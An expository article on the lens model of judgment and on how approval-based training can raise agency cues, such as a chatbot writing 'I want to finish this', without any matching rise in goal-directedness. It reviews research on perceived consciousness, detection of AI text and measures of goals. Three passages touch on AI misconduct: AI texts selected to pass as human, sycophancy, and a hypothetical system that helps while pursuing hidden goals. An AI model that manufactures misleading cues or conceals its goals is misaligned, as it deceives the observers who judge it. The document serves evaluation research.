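# Why optimization pressure breaks the ecological validity of agency cues

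## What is an agency cue, and how is the validity of a cue measured?

An agency cue is an observable feature of behaviour or text from which people infer that its source has goals. The plainest example is a stated want. When a chatbot partway through a long task writes "I want to finish this", the person reading infers that it has the goal of finishing. A system's reflections on itself can have the same effect, and so can persistence after a setback. People routinely read one another by such cues, usually with fair success, since someone who says she wants to finish a job will more often than not keep working at it.

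The reader infers goal-directedness, which is behaviour that centres on an outcome and adjusts to keep reaching it. One could test for it by interrupting the chatbot, or taking away a tool it was using, and watching whether it finds another way to complete the task. The sentence alone does not show whether a system is goal-directed, because a system can write it and drop the task at the next message, or pursue an outcome tenaciously without ever mentioning a want. Goal-directedness is also different from consciousness or likeness to a human being. A chess program chooses every move to help it win, but hardly anyone thinks it feels anything.

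A cue is useful only to the extent that it correlates with the property it is taken to indicate. In people, the two correlate because of how people come to say what they say. Whether they correlate in an AI system depends on how that system came to produce the cue, and chatbots write as they do partly because people approved of that kind of writing.

### Training on approval

Developers usually start with a base model, which has learned to continue text, and adjust it to produce responses that people score highly. This adjustment is called feedback training. In the common procedure, people called raters compare pairs of responses to the same prompt. Developers use these comparisons to train a reward model, which scores any response, and then change the chatbot so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Optimization pressure is how strongly this process favours high-scoring responses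 over what the base model would have written. An observer is someone, such as a user or safety researcher, who later judges whether the trained system has goals. Most observers have never been raters, and a feature that pleased raters may not help observers make that judgment.

The reward model's score is a proxy, a measurable quantity that people optimize in place of what they care about. In a 1975 paper on British monetary management, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once people put pressure on it for control, a remark now known as Goodhart's law. Scott Garrabrant later argued that the name covers at least four mechanisms, and *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) gave a simple model of each. In regressional Goodhart, selecting for an imperfect proxy also selects for noise. In extremal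 Goodhart, selection pushes cases into an unfamiliar range where the relation between proxy and goal no longer holds. In causal Goodhart, someone breaks that relation by intervening on the proxy or on whatever connects it to the goal. In adversarial Goodhart, an agent with other goals exploits the proxy.

These definitions must be extended somewhat to fit agency cues. Manheim and Garrabrant assume an optimizer who uses a proxy to pursue a goal. A developer who trains a system on approval wants good answers, and is seldom trying to make the system goal-directed or even make it look that way. Training optimizes the approval score, and an agency cue becomes more frequent if it happens to raise that score. This may break the relation between the cue and agency, which a third party, the observer, relies on. The four mechanisms still apply, because each describes how pressure on one variable changes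 its relation to another, regardless of who cares about that relation. But the developer may have no reason to notice the damage, since raters can be more satisfied than ever even when the cue no longer indicates agency.

### The lens model

The lens model gives psychologists a more exact way to say that a cue "stops meaning anything." Egon Brunswik, who studied visual perception, built the model on an analogy drawn by his colleague Fritz Heider, and in 1955 Kenneth Hammond applied it to clinical judgment. Researchers have since used it to study physicians, investors, weather forecasters and many others. In *Brunswik's Lens Model*, Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues describe it more as a framework for studying judgment than as a theory of judgment.

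The model starts from a criterion, the true state that a judge wants to know but cannot observe directly. For the reader of the chatbot's message, the criterion is how goal-directed the system is. The judge can observe cues, which here are the stated want, a comment on an earlier mistake, and a second attempt after an error. The judge combines the cues into a judgment, such as a rating from 0 to 10 of how strongly the system is pursuing something. In the usual diagram, lines fan out from the criterion to the cues and then converge on the judgment, like light passing through a lens.

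Ecological validity is how strongly a cue relates to the criterion in a given population of cases. Cue utilization is how strongly the judge's verdicts depend on a cue, whether or not the cue is valid. Achievement is the correlation between verdicts and criterion over many cases. *The Reality of "Real-Life" Neuroscience* uses the example of guessing a stranger's age to show that validity and utilization need not correspond. To extend this example, grey hair loses most of its validity in a town where everyone dyes it, but a visitor may still rely on it.

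In Hammond's original application, ten clinical psychologists estimated the IQ of 78 patients from the patients' responses to a Rorschach inkblot test, and the researchers compared these estimates with scores on a standard IQ test. The median achievement was 0.47. Dhami and Mumpower (2018), in *Kenneth R. Hammond’s contributions to the study of judgment and decision making*, add that the best linear combination of the four most valid inkblot cues correlated 0.479 with IQ, so the typical clinician did about as well as that combination. When the clinicians could also read what the patients had said during the test, the median rose to 0.64. The extra information helped, whereas more skill in using the same four cues could have added very little. Some clinicians also relied on invalid cues, and others neglected valid ones.

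Brunswik's diagram of the lens model included "stray causes", unknown variables that affect the cues without coming from the criterion. Later versions replaced these with a vaguer element. An agency cue in a chatbot has at least two obvious candidates for stray causes. A model that learned from human writing can produce "I want to" because humans write it, and a model that went through feedback training can produce it because raters liked it. Neither process need involve any goal of the system's own. Feedback training could therefore strengthen a stray cause, and an observer who sees only the cue cannot tell from one sentence which cause produced it.

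Brunswik coined the term "ecological validity" for the correlation between a cue and a state of the environment, but most psychologists now use it to mean that an experiment resembles everyday life. *The ‘Real-World Approach’ and Its Problems* (Holleman, Hooge and colleagues, 2020) traces this change to later writers who confused the term with representative design, Brunswik's separate demand that experimenters sample their situations from the population to which they want to generalize. In Brunswik's sense, the cues people rely on may have an ecological validity of zero even in a highly realistic study, such as one of people chatting with an assistant at home on their own tasks, and a contrived laboratory task can contain a cue with a validity of 0.9.

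### Correlation and slope

Brunswik measured validity with a correlation coefficient. Much of the later literature works with regression weights. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, write the criterion Y_e as a weighted sum of the cues X_1 to X_k plus an error:

Y_e = β_e,1·X_1 + β_e,2·X_2 + … + β_e,k·X_k + ε_e

Here β_e,j is the weight of cue j in the environment. With a single cue, it is the slope of the regression line of criterion on cue, which is how much the expected criterion rises when the cue rises by one unit. The correlation r measures how tightly the cases cluster around that line. The slope equals r·σ_Y/σ_X, where σ_X and σ_Y are the standard deviations of the cue and the criterion. The slope and the correlation are therefore equal when the two standard deviations are equal, and they can differ when the spread of either variable changes.

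Selection can lower the correlation between a cue and a criterion without changing the slope. Suppose that both have a standard deviation of 1 and correlate 0.6, so the slope is also 0.6. Now keep only cases from a narrow band of cue values, so that the cue's standard deviation falls to 0.3, and assume that the relation is linear with equally large errors everywhere. The slope remains 0.6, but the correlation drops to about 0.22, because most of the variation left in the criterion is error. One more unit of the cue should still move an estimate of the criterion by the same amount, but the cue is now close to useless for telling the remaining systems apart. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* (Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann, 2013) counts this effect, known as restriction of range, among the artifacts that distort published lens model figures.

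The slope can also fall while the correlation stays the same. If every system came to express twice as much of the cue as before, the correlation would still be 0.6 but the slope would be 0.3, so an observer using the old line would draw conclusions twice as strong as the evidence warrants. If every system instead expressed one extra unit of the cue, regardless of its goals, neither the correlation nor the slope would change, but the old line would overestimate every system's goal-directedness by 0.6. Achievement doesn't reflect this error either, because it is also a correlation, so an observer who ascribes far too much purpose to all chatbots alike can score as high as one who gets the level right.

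When a regression includes several cues, each cue's weight describes what it adds when the others are held fixed. Stated wants might correlate with goal-directedness only because systems that state wants also tend to persist after setbacks. If so, adding persistence to the regression would reduce the weight of stated wants to zero, even though stated wants would still correlate with the criterion. Kaufmann and colleagues also note that if cues don't combine additively, the importance of any one of them may be hard or impossible to assess.

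### The lens model equation

The same kind of regression describes the judge. Replace the criterion with the judge's verdict Y_s and the weights become β_s,j, the importance that the judge gives to each cue. Achievement then depends on how well the two regressions fit and how well they match each other. A group of papers worked this out in 1964, and the version that became standard reads:

r_a = G·R_e·R_s + C·√(1−R_e²)·√(1−R_s²)

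The terms are these:

- r_a is achievement, the correlation between verdicts and criterion.
- R_e is environmental predictability, the multiple correlation of the cues with the criterion. It measures how well the best linear combination of the cues would do.
- R_s is the judge's consistency, the multiple correlation of the cues with the verdicts. It is high when the judge applies nearly the same linear rule to case after case.
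- G is matching, the correlation between the criterion as the cues predict it and the verdict as the cues predict it. It is high when the judge weights the cues much as the environment does.
- C is the correlation between the two error terms. It differs from zero when the judge picks up something that the linear model of the cues leaves out, such as a cue the researcher forgot to record or a combination of cues that matters only jointly.

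The equation follows from splitting the criterion and the verdict each into a part the cues predict and a remainder. If both variables have a standard deviation of 1, the predicted parts have standard deviations R_e and R_s, and the remainders have √(1−R_e²) and √(1−R_s²). The predicted part of one variable does not correlate with the remainder of the other, because regression leaves remainders uncorrelated with the cues. So the correlation between criterion and verdict is the contribution of the two predicted parts, G·R_e·R_s, plus that of the two remainders.

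Suppose C is zero for an observer of chatbots. The cues predict goal-directedness well (R_e = 0.8), she applies her rule consistently (R_s = 0.9), and her weights suit the environment (G = 0.9), so her achievement is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 0.65. Then the chatbots change. The cues now predict goal-directedness poorly (R_e = 0.3), and her weights suit the environment less well (G = 0.5). She still reads transcripts the same way, so R_s stays at 0.9, but her achievement falls to about 0.14.

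Relearning the weights could improve her achievement only a little. When C is zero, achievement cannot exceed R_e, so even a perfectly consistent observer with perfect weights would reach at most 0.3. A positive C can raise achievement above that limit. If she also noticed something outside the recorded cues and C were 0.3, her achievement would be about 0.26 instead of 0.14, with no change in how she uses the cues. An observer whose usual cues have failed may therefore gain more from finding new information than from thinking harder about the information she already has.

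She may not notice the drop. The equation does not measure confidence, and a rule that gives a clear answer every time will probably still feel reliable. Comparing notes with colleagues does not help either. Suppose that a second observer uses the same weights with the same consistency, and that their errors are independent. The equation also applies to two judges, and it gives a correlation between their verdicts of 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81, both before and after the systems change. Two people can agree at 0.81 while each correlates with the truth at 0.14, because they agree by using the cues in the same way, whether or not the cues still track the truth.

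The problem is acute when nobody can measure the criterion. In another of the early studies that Dhami and Mumpower recount, clinicians judged from psychological tests how patients responded to surgical anaesthesia. No objective outcome was available, so Hammond could compare a medical clinician's judgments with a psychologist's but could not tell whether either was right. Designs like this, which model the judge but not the environment, have become the most common use of the lens model. Researchers who survey people about whether a chatbot has goals can likewise learn which cues people use and how far they agree, but they need an independent test of goal-directedness to establish whether those cues are valid.

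People can judge consistently with almost no accuracy. In four of the studies that Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann collected, psychological professionals judged whether patients or inmates would become violent, or whether people taking a lie-detector test were telling the truth. Their average consistency was 0.85, but their average achievement was only 0.10. The weak point was matching, at 0.17, while environmental predictability was 0.80. The consistency and predictability figures may be inflated, since three of the four tasks had 17 to 19 cues and only 33 to 40 cases, and a regression with that many predictors can fit noise very well. Achievement, which is what matters to the people being judged, does not depend on a regression.

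### How well people judge

Meta-analyses give some idea of how typical such failures are. The working paper by Karelaia and Hogarth pools almost 320,000 individual judgments from 259 task environments in 78 papers and reports mean achievement of 0.55. The journal version, *Determinants of linear judgment* (2008), uses a slightly different set of 249 environments from 86 papers and also reports fairly high achievement. The 2013 meta-analysis is smaller and reports lower achievement, at 0.39 after correcting for sampling error alone and 0.45 after also correcting for measurement error and other artifacts.

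| Mean value | Karelaia and Hogarth, 259 environments | Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann, up to 49 tasks, sampling error only | The same tasks, further artifacts corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achievement (r_a) | 0.55 | 0.39 | 0.45 |
| Matching (G) | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| Consistency (R_s) | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Environmental predictability (R_e) | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.81 |

Karelaia and Hogarth also report a mean C of 0.05, which suggests that judges get rather little from outside the linear model.

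One difference between the two collections may matter for chatbots. The 2013 analysis left out studies in which judges received feedback on their accuracy or could learn during the task, and the larger one kept them. *Brunswik’s fundamental principle explained* (Scholten, Schumacher and Kelber, 2026) gives an example of such learning, in which a tourist in Manhattan guesses the heights of skyscrapers, hears the true height from a guide after each guess, and gradually comes to use cues according to their validity. The paper also cites evidence that people who know little about an environment begin by relying on cues that stand out, whatever their validity. A stated want is a cue that stands out, and when a chatbot user concludes that the system wanted to finish the task, nobody tells her whether it did. The lower figure is therefore the better comparison, though it may still overstate her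 achievement, because it averages over tasks as different as forecasting temperature, where achievement reached 0.96, and judging people. Students who judged a person's intelligence from recordings reached between 0.22 and 0.38, and students who judged the rapport between people in videotaped debates reached 0.19 and 0.28. None of the 31 studies in that collection asked anyone whether a machine had goals, so this evidence is about human judgment in general.

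In the larger meta-analysis, environmental predictability had almost no correlation with the judges' consistency (0.08) or with matching (−0.01). Karelaia and Hogarth read this as good news about human ability, since people perform about as well on their side of the lens in noisy environments as in predictable ones. But it also suggests that judges are, on average, no less consistent where cues are weak, so their consistency seems not to give observers any warning that validity has dropped. The evidence for this is indirect, because the correlations compare different groups of judges in different tasks, and no judge saw a familiar cue lose its validity. Scholten and colleagues object more generally that the equation assigns each judge one fixed set of weights and so cannot show when, or whether, a person changes them.

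### Validity in a population

A cue's ecological validity depends on the population of situations as well as on the cue. Dhami and Mumpower explain that Hammond treated validities as formal properties of such a population, along with the number of cues, their distributions and their correlations with each other. He held that researchers should generalize over situations by the same logic they use to generalize over people. A validity estimated on one population therefore carries over to another only if the two are alike in these properties. The same sentence, "I want to finish this", has one validity among messages from human colleagues, another among the outputs of a base model, and possibly a third among the outputs of that model after feedback training.

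Suppose, as an invented example, that 50 of 100 systems are goal-directed. At first, 40 of the goal-directed systems say they want things, and so do 10 of the others. The correlation between cue and criterion is 0.6, and a system that says it wants something has an 80% chance of being goal-directed. Training on approval then teaches nearly all the systems to say they want things, because raters find it engaging. Now 48 of the goal-directed systems do it, and so do 42 of the others. No system has gained or lost a goal, but the correlation has fallen to 0.2. The slope, which for a yes-or-no cue is the share of goal-directed systems among those that show the cue minus the share among those that don't, has fallen less, from 0.6 to 0.33. A system that says it wants something now has a 53% chance of being goal-directed, barely above the 50% base rate. An observer who learned the cue on the earlier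 population will expect 20% of the systems that show it to have no goals, when the true share is 47%.

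## Which cues do people use to judge language models, and how valid are they?

Researchers have learned more about which cues people use to judge real language models than about how goal-directed those models are, which they would need to measure to tell whether the cues are valid. But the most detailed studies of cues asked people whether a text seemed conscious or human, not whether its source had goals.

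### Cues to consciousness

*Identifying Features that Shape Perceived Consciousness in Large Language Model-based AI* (Kang, Yun and colleagues, 2025) studied what makes a chatbot's writing seem conscious. The researchers generated 39 dialogues with Claude 3 Opus, a 2024 Anthropic model, and picked out 99 passages. Three of them rated every passage from 1 to 5 on eight features: metacognitive self-reflection (the chatbot treats itself as a distinct entity and examines its internal states), logical reasoning, empathy, emotionality, knowledge, fluency, unexpectedness, and expressing a distinct point of view. Then 123 adults in South Korea, who knew that an AI had written the passages, rated how conscious each one seemed.

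The researchers fitted a separate regression for each participant, so the coefficients estimate that person's cue utilization. After correction for multiple tests, 82 of the 123 regressions were significant. Self-reflection raised perceived consciousness in 39 of them and expressed emotion raised it in 35. Displayed knowledge, the main negative predictor, lowered it in 39. Empathy made little difference. Participants seem to have responded much more to a chatbot that described its own feelings than to one that recognized someone else's.

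Even self-reflection reached significance for fewer than half of the 82 participants. This may partly be because 99 passages are too few to reliably separate eight features that tend to occur together, so a participant could have used a cue without its coefficient reaching significance. But participants also seem to have judged differently. A cluster analysis sorted them into seven groups. One responded mainly to self-reflection, another to emotion, a third to unexpected replies, and a fourth to knowledge, which lowered perceived consciousness. Fluency raised perceived consciousness in one group and lowered it in another. If that split is real, training chatbots to be more fluent will make them seem more conscious to some people and less conscious to others, and an average weight for fluency would hide both effects.

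Participants who knew more about language models thought it more likely that Claude 3 Opus was conscious (a rank correlation of 0.34), as did those who used chatbots more often (0.31). The survey cannot show whether using chatbots leads to this belief or believers use chatbots more.

The coefficients deserve some caution. The researchers scored the features themselves, and their stated rule was to settle disagreements of more than 4 points. This is probably a misprint, because scores on a scale from 1 to 5 can't differ by more than 4. They also chose the passages by hand, so the coefficients might differ for ordinary chatbot replies, which presumably contain fewer long reflections on the self.

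### Stated wants and agency

None of the eight features is a stated want. Newer work on human-like language covers a wider range. *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2025) tracks 13 behaviours in four AI systems. One language model plays the user in five-turn conversations, three others label most of the behaviours in the replies, and a separate study with 1,101 people tests whether people see a system as more human-like when it shows the behaviours more often. Pawar, Masud and colleagues (2026), in *Not What, But How*, started with 13 cues and kept nine, including desires, agency, emotions and claims to a personal history. They used a language model to look for these cues in about 1.1 million replies to questions from Reddit.

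Two human annotators checked a sample of 150 replies and accepted the model's labels for desires in 96% and 97% of cases, and for agency in 95% and 96%. But many of the cues were rare, so a labeller that always answered "absent" would also be right most of the time.

Pawar and colleagues left out cues of embodiment, such as a claim to have walked or eaten, because text alone cannot verify them, but it cannot verify a desire either. The label "desires" means that a reply expresses a want, and the label "agency" means that it presents its source as an agent. These labels are useful for counting agency cues before and after training, but they don't show whether the cues are valid.

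### Cues to a human author

Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2023), in *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, came closest to a full lens analysis, because they knew the criterion for every text, which was whether a person or an AI system had written it. They asked people to make that judgment about short self-descriptions. The human texts came from the lodging site Airbnb, the dating site OkCupid and the freelancing site Guru. To generate the AI texts, they trained a version of GPT-2 on the Airbnb profiles and a version of GPT-3 on the others. OpenAI introduced these models in 2019 and 2020, and current systems write far better, so the results describe an earlier generation of AI text.

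Across six experiments, 4,600 participants read a total of 7,600 self-descriptions. In the three main experiments, they identified the source correctly 50 to 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Half of the participants in the dating experiment could earn a $3 bonus by judging at least 9 of 12 texts correctly, but their accuracy was only 51.6%. In the professional experiment, half of the participants learned after every rating whether they had been right, and their accuracy was 51.2%. The feedback result is weaker evidence than the bonus result because 12 texts give a person very little chance to discover a cue only slightly related to authorship.

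The participants agreed with one another slightly more often than chance (Fleiss' kappa was 0.07, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), which suggests that they shared some cues. To find these cues, the researchers computed or collected about 180 features of the texts and narrowed them to 15. They then estimated utilization with a regression predicting which texts participants took to be AI-generated, and validity with a regression predicting which texts really were. The table gives eight of the 15 features. An odds ratio above 1 means that a feature is associated with AI, and one below 1 with a human author.

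| Feature of the text | Odds ratio, participants judged it AI | Odds ratio, it was AI |
|---|---|---|
| Repetitive content | 1.083 | 1.470 |
| Nonsensical content | 1.105 | 1.233 |
| Grammatical problems | 1.048 | 0.851 |
| Rare word pairs | 1.042 | 0.666 |
| Long words | 1.034 | 0.783 |
| Contractions | 0.947 | 1.134 |
| First-person pronouns | 0.925 | 0.992 |
| Family words | 0.910 | 1.014 |

Participants correctly took repetition and nonsense as signs of AI, though they gave repetition too little weight. They also took first-person pronouns and talk of family as signs of a human author, but neither was significantly related to authorship. Rare word pairs were about as informative as repetition. They indicated a human author, but participants took them as a sign of AI, which makes judgments less accurate than ignoring the cue would.

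The 15 pairs of odds ratios allow a rough estimate of matching, the term G in the lens model equation. If the features were uncorrelated and on a common scale, G would be about 0.08, compared with an average of 0.63 or higher in the meta-analyses of human judgment. That assumption is surely not quite true, but the estimate fits the near-chance accuracy.

Participants would have done somewhat better if they had used the cues well. The researchers had separate workers label each text as nonsensical or repetitive. A simple rule that called a text AI-generated when at least one in three labellers marked it as either was correct 58.8% of the time, compared with 51.7% for the participants. This comparison slightly favours the rule, because it pools the opinions of two or three people. A rule that also used rare word pairs in the right direction might do better, but 58.8% is low enough to suggest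 that the valid cues people could easily spot were weak.

Some of these validities also seemed to depend on which model wrote the text, although the settings differed in other ways too. Nonsense distinguished AI texts mainly in the Airbnb profiles, where the AI texts came from the older GPT-2. Grammatical problems indicated a human author mostly in the two settings that used GPT-3. It would therefore be a mistake to apply the numbers in the table to a current chatbot.

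### Selecting texts that seem human

Jakesch and colleagues then tested whether they could exploit the cues. They generated a large number of new profiles in each of the three settings and scored them with classifiers trained on the earlier participants' judgments. They drew 100 profiles from the top-scoring 20% in each setting and showed them to new participants, along with human texts and unselected AI texts. The new participants judged the selected texts human 65.7% of the time, compared with 51.7% for the human texts and 51.6% for the unselected AI texts. In the professional setting, the figure for selected texts was 71%. One of these was supposedly written by a freelancer looking for work, and it begins by introducing a mother of three and grandmother of two.

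Selecting the AI texts made the participants' verdicts less accurate than chance. In an equal mix of human texts and unselected AI texts, they would have been right almost exactly half the time. With selected AI texts, they would have been right only 43% of the time, counting "not sure" as a verdict of AI, as the researchers did. Only 44% of the texts they called human would have been written by humans. The selected texts were still written by AI, and the participants had no reason to suspect that anything had changed.

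The pressure was also mild, because the researchers kept one text in five and never retrained the models. But they selected texts directly on a prediction of what observers would conclude. Feedback training selects on raters' approval, so it produces a similar effect only if raters favour the same cues.

### From humanness to goals

None of these studies asked participants whether a system had goals. Perceived consciousness and perceived humanness may well be related to perceived agency, but they can differ from it. A reader might think a chatbot's description of a sunset sounds conscious without supposing that the chatbot is trying to achieve anything. And a person who decides that a human wrote a dating profile would infer that whoever wrote it has goals only because people generally do.

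Some of the cues people use to judge consciousness probably also affect whether a system seems to have goals. Self-reflection and expressed emotion are plausible examples, since people who describe their feelings often go on to say what they want. It is less certain that each cue has the same effect on both judgments. In Kang and colleagues' study, displayed knowledge made Claude 3 Opus seem less conscious, but a detailed and well-informed plan could easily make a system seem more purposeful. Their results cannot settle whether it does.

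Validity figures for authorship do not carry over to goal-directedness, because a cue's validity is measured against one particular criterion. First-person pronouns had no validity as a cue to authorship in 2023, but they could still be a valid cue to goal-directedness. People judging goals may also share cues that have no validity, keep using them when money is at stake, and fail to notice when someone selects for them. Testing that hypothesis requires a criterion for goal-directedness.

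### The criterion problem

Jakesch and colleagues could calculate validity because they had a record of who wrote each text. No such record exists for a language model's goals. Researchers might ask a chatbot what it wants, or ask experts to read its transcripts, but both methods use agency cues to measure goal-directedness. Stated wants would then correlate with measured goal-directedness partly because they helped determine the score. A validity study needs a measure of goal-directedness that does not depend on the cue being tested.

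One candidate comes from MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*. They build on an idea of the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that we may ascribe goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness or MEG, is the improvement in prediction that comes from supposing that a system pursues a given goal instead of choosing at random:

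MEG_U(π) = max E_π[ Σ_D ( log π_maxent(D | Pa_D) − log(1/|dom(D)|) ) ]

Here π is the system's policy, its rule for picking actions, and U is a utility function representing the goal. D stands for each decision, Pa_D for the information available at that decision, and |dom(D)| for the number of options. Each policy π_maxent models an agent that pursues U with some level of success and otherwise acts as randomly as possible. Taking the maximum selects the model that best predicts the system, so a clumsy agent can still count as goal-directed.

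Suppose a mouse must go left or right to reach a piece of cheese, and goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best model of a cheese-seeking mouse gives this mouse's choices an average log probability of −0.50, while a coin flip gives −0.69, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always reaches the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options, and so does a mouse that always avoids it, because its behaviour is just as predictable from where the cheese is.

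The score depends heavily on which outcomes are measured. If the outcome is the system's own action, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, because some utility function rewards exactly what the system does. MacDermott and colleagues therefore warn that measuring a language model against the text it outputs would not be very insightful. A chatbot that wrote "I want to finish this" at every opportunity would count as perfectly goal-directed towards writing that sentence. Testing the sentence as a cue requires a different outcome, such as whether the chatbot finishes the task after an interruption.

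MEG also requires researchers to run different policies in the system's environment, and MacDermott and colleagues tried it only in a small grid world. A low score doesn't rule out goals, because the system may be pursuing an outcome that nobody measured.

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tested actual chatbots. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, which separates it from ability:

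GD = (E[R_π] − E[R_π0]) / (E[R_π*c] − E[R_π0])

R is the reward on a task, π is the model's actual policy, π0 is a policy that acts at random, and π*c is one that makes full use of the model's capabilities. A score of 1 means the model did as well as its capabilities allow, even if it did badly on the task, and 0 means it did no better than chance.

To estimate what a model could do, the researchers tested it on the parts of a task separately. In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using noisy measurements of each block's height. The researchers measured how accurately the model estimated heights when that was its only job, simulated the towers it would build with that accuracy, and compared them with the towers it did build. They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in the spring of 2025. Most fell short of full goal-directedness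 on some tasks, often because they took fewer measurements when measuring was only the first step of a larger job. Prompting one of the models to "really go for it" helped, but the model still fell short.

In one transcript, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take multiple measurements, and then built a suboptimal tower without taking them. An observer who relied on the written reflection would have overrated the model's commitment to the task. One transcript is not enough to establish how valid the cue is, but in this run the cue did not match the behavioural criterion.

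The same experiments nearly provide an estimate of how valid persistence is as a cue. In one test, a tower fell down during construction, and the model could rebuild it or give up. Ranking the eight models by their willingness to rebuild gave the same order as the main measure, except for the three Gemini models. In another test, ranking them by how many times they measured a single block gave a similar order, with one exception. Persistence may therefore have some validity among these models. But Everitt and colleagues point out that a language model can also get stuck in a loop and repeat the same output, a malfunction that looks like determination.

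The study offers no comparable figure for stated wants, and eight models would be too few to give a precise one. An observed correlation of 0.6 across eight models is compatible with a true value from about −0.2 to 0.9. Everitt and colleagues also measured only how well models pursue goals set in a prompt, which they note leaves out intrinsic goals and those that come from training. When a chatbot says it wants to keep a conversation going, the criterion is whether it acts to prolong conversations, and that may have little to do with its skill and effort at stacking blocks.

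### Realist and interpretivist criteria

These measures leave open what a goal is. For a realist, a goal is a state inside the system that causes it to act as it does, and behaviour is evidence of that state. An interpretivist, following Dennett, holds that a system has a goal to the extent that ascribing the goal helps to explain and predict its behaviour, whatever its internal workings. MEG quantifies the interpretivist's criterion, but a realist would also want to examine the system's internal states.

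Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied both behaviour and internal representations in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They argue that behaviour alone can mislead, because an agent may fail for lack of ability, and a system with other goals may behave well when doing so serves those goals. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, navigate a grid towards a goal square, and trained probes, which are classifiers that read information from a model's internal activations. The probes recovered plans several moves long and a coarse map of the agent's and goal's positions. The agent's moves were broadly consistent with both. This is some evidence of the internal organization that a realist looks for. However, the prompt had supplied the goal, and a system can represent where a goal square is without being disposed to reach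 it.

The behavioural half of the study shows how persistence and similar cues can mislead. In some grids the researchers placed a key that opened nothing and had no use in the task. The agent picked it up in 17% of the runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards it. Someone watching might reasonably have concluded that the agent wanted the key. An interpretivist might agree, if attributing a desire for keys predicted the agent's moves well enough elsewhere.

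Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that either approach measures an objective property. They argue that behaviour usually fits more than one goal. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece of cheese, or any cheese, or only to stop being hungry. Their objection to probes is that different systems can realize the same goal in different ways. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and a classifier given the networks' weights could not identify which task each had learned. This is weak evidence against probes like those of Arghal and colleagues, which read activations instead of weights, and Rajcic and Søgaard concede that the classifier may be at fault. Their point that the same behaviour fits several descriptions of a goal is harder to answer, because researchers have to choose a description before they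 can measure anything.

Realists and interpretivists can both ask how valid a stated want is as a cue. For a realist, validity is how strongly the statement correlates, across a population of systems, with an internal state that drives the system towards what it says it wants. For an interpretivist, it depends on whether the systems that state the want are also the ones whose other behaviour the goal predicts. Both must exclude the statement itself from the criterion, and on both views the correlation may fall when training makes the statement more common. Even if every measurement depends on the choice of tasks, outcomes and goal descriptions, researchers can hold those choices fixed and compare a base model with its trained successor.

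Interpretivists and realists can still disagree about the same system. A system might say it wants to help, and help in every situation, because helping serves an internal process aimed at something else. An interpretivist would count the system's statement as accurate, at least until a different goal predicted its behaviour better in some situation, while a realist would already count it as false.

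## When does feedback training select on an agency cue?

Feedback training makes an agency cue more common if, among the responses the base model would give to the same prompt, those with the cue tend to score higher, and rarer if they tend to score lower. This can happen without anyone having the cue in mind. Developers ask raters which of two answers they prefer, not whether the system that wrote them has goals. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026), a paper on how much evidence language models' statements about themselves provide, adds that nobody checks the model's internal states at this stage either.

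### From comparisons to a trained model

In the procedure that Lambert (2026) describes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, feedback training starts from a model that developers have already trained to follow instructions.

The reward model usually learns scores that reproduce the raters' choices through the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(y preferred to y′) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(y) − r(y′)))

Here r(y) is the score, or reward, of response y. Two responses with equal rewards each win half the time, and a response whose reward is 0.5 higher wins 62% of the time. Raters compare responses to the same prompt, so only reward differences within a prompt count.

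Feedback training gives each response a single score. Lambert contrasts this with instruction training, which adjusts the model's prediction of one token (a word-sized piece of text) at a time. If a clear explanation ends with "I want to get this right for you", raters may choose the response for its explanation, but training will also make the closing sentence more likely. Over many comparisons, these accidental effects should roughly cancel out, unless the sentence regularly appears alongside something raters like.

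Lambert thinks feedback training mostly shapes style. He gives two replies to someone panicking about a presentation, one blunt and one that first acknowledges how stressful it sounds. Feedback training moves a model from one manner to the other. Stated wants and expressed emotion are partly matters of style, so this training could easily change them.

Raters also reward qualities that nobody asked them to judge. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) cites earlier studies in which people overestimated how factual assertive responses were and preferred responses that agreed with them. A rater might similarly take "I really want to solve this" as a sign of effort.

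Some developers skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the preferred and rejected responses, a method called direct preference optimization. A cue can still become more common if it tends to occur in the preferred responses.

### How far a cue shifts

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how much training changes the frequency of a feature. RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) is the usual name for feedback training with a reward model. They studied sycophancy, the tendency to endorse a user's false belief, but their result holds for any bounded feature g of a response. For example, g can be 1 if the response states a want and 0 if it doesn't.

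They treat training as a trade-off. The trained model π should earn a high reward without moving too far from the base model:

maximize E_π[r] − (1/β)·KL(π ‖ π_base)

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ, and β is the optimization pressure. The best solution multiplies the base model's probability of each response by e^(βr) and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1:

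π_β(y) = π_base(y)·e^(βr(y)) / Z

where Z is the average of e^(βr) over the base model's responses. The new average of g is therefore E[g·e^(βr)]/Z. Subtracting the old average, E[g], leaves a covariance:

change in the average of g = Cov(g, e^(βr)) / Z

When β is small, e^(βr) is close to 1 + βr and Z is close to 1, so the change is about β·Cov(g, r). These averages and covariances are over the base model's possible responses to one prompt.

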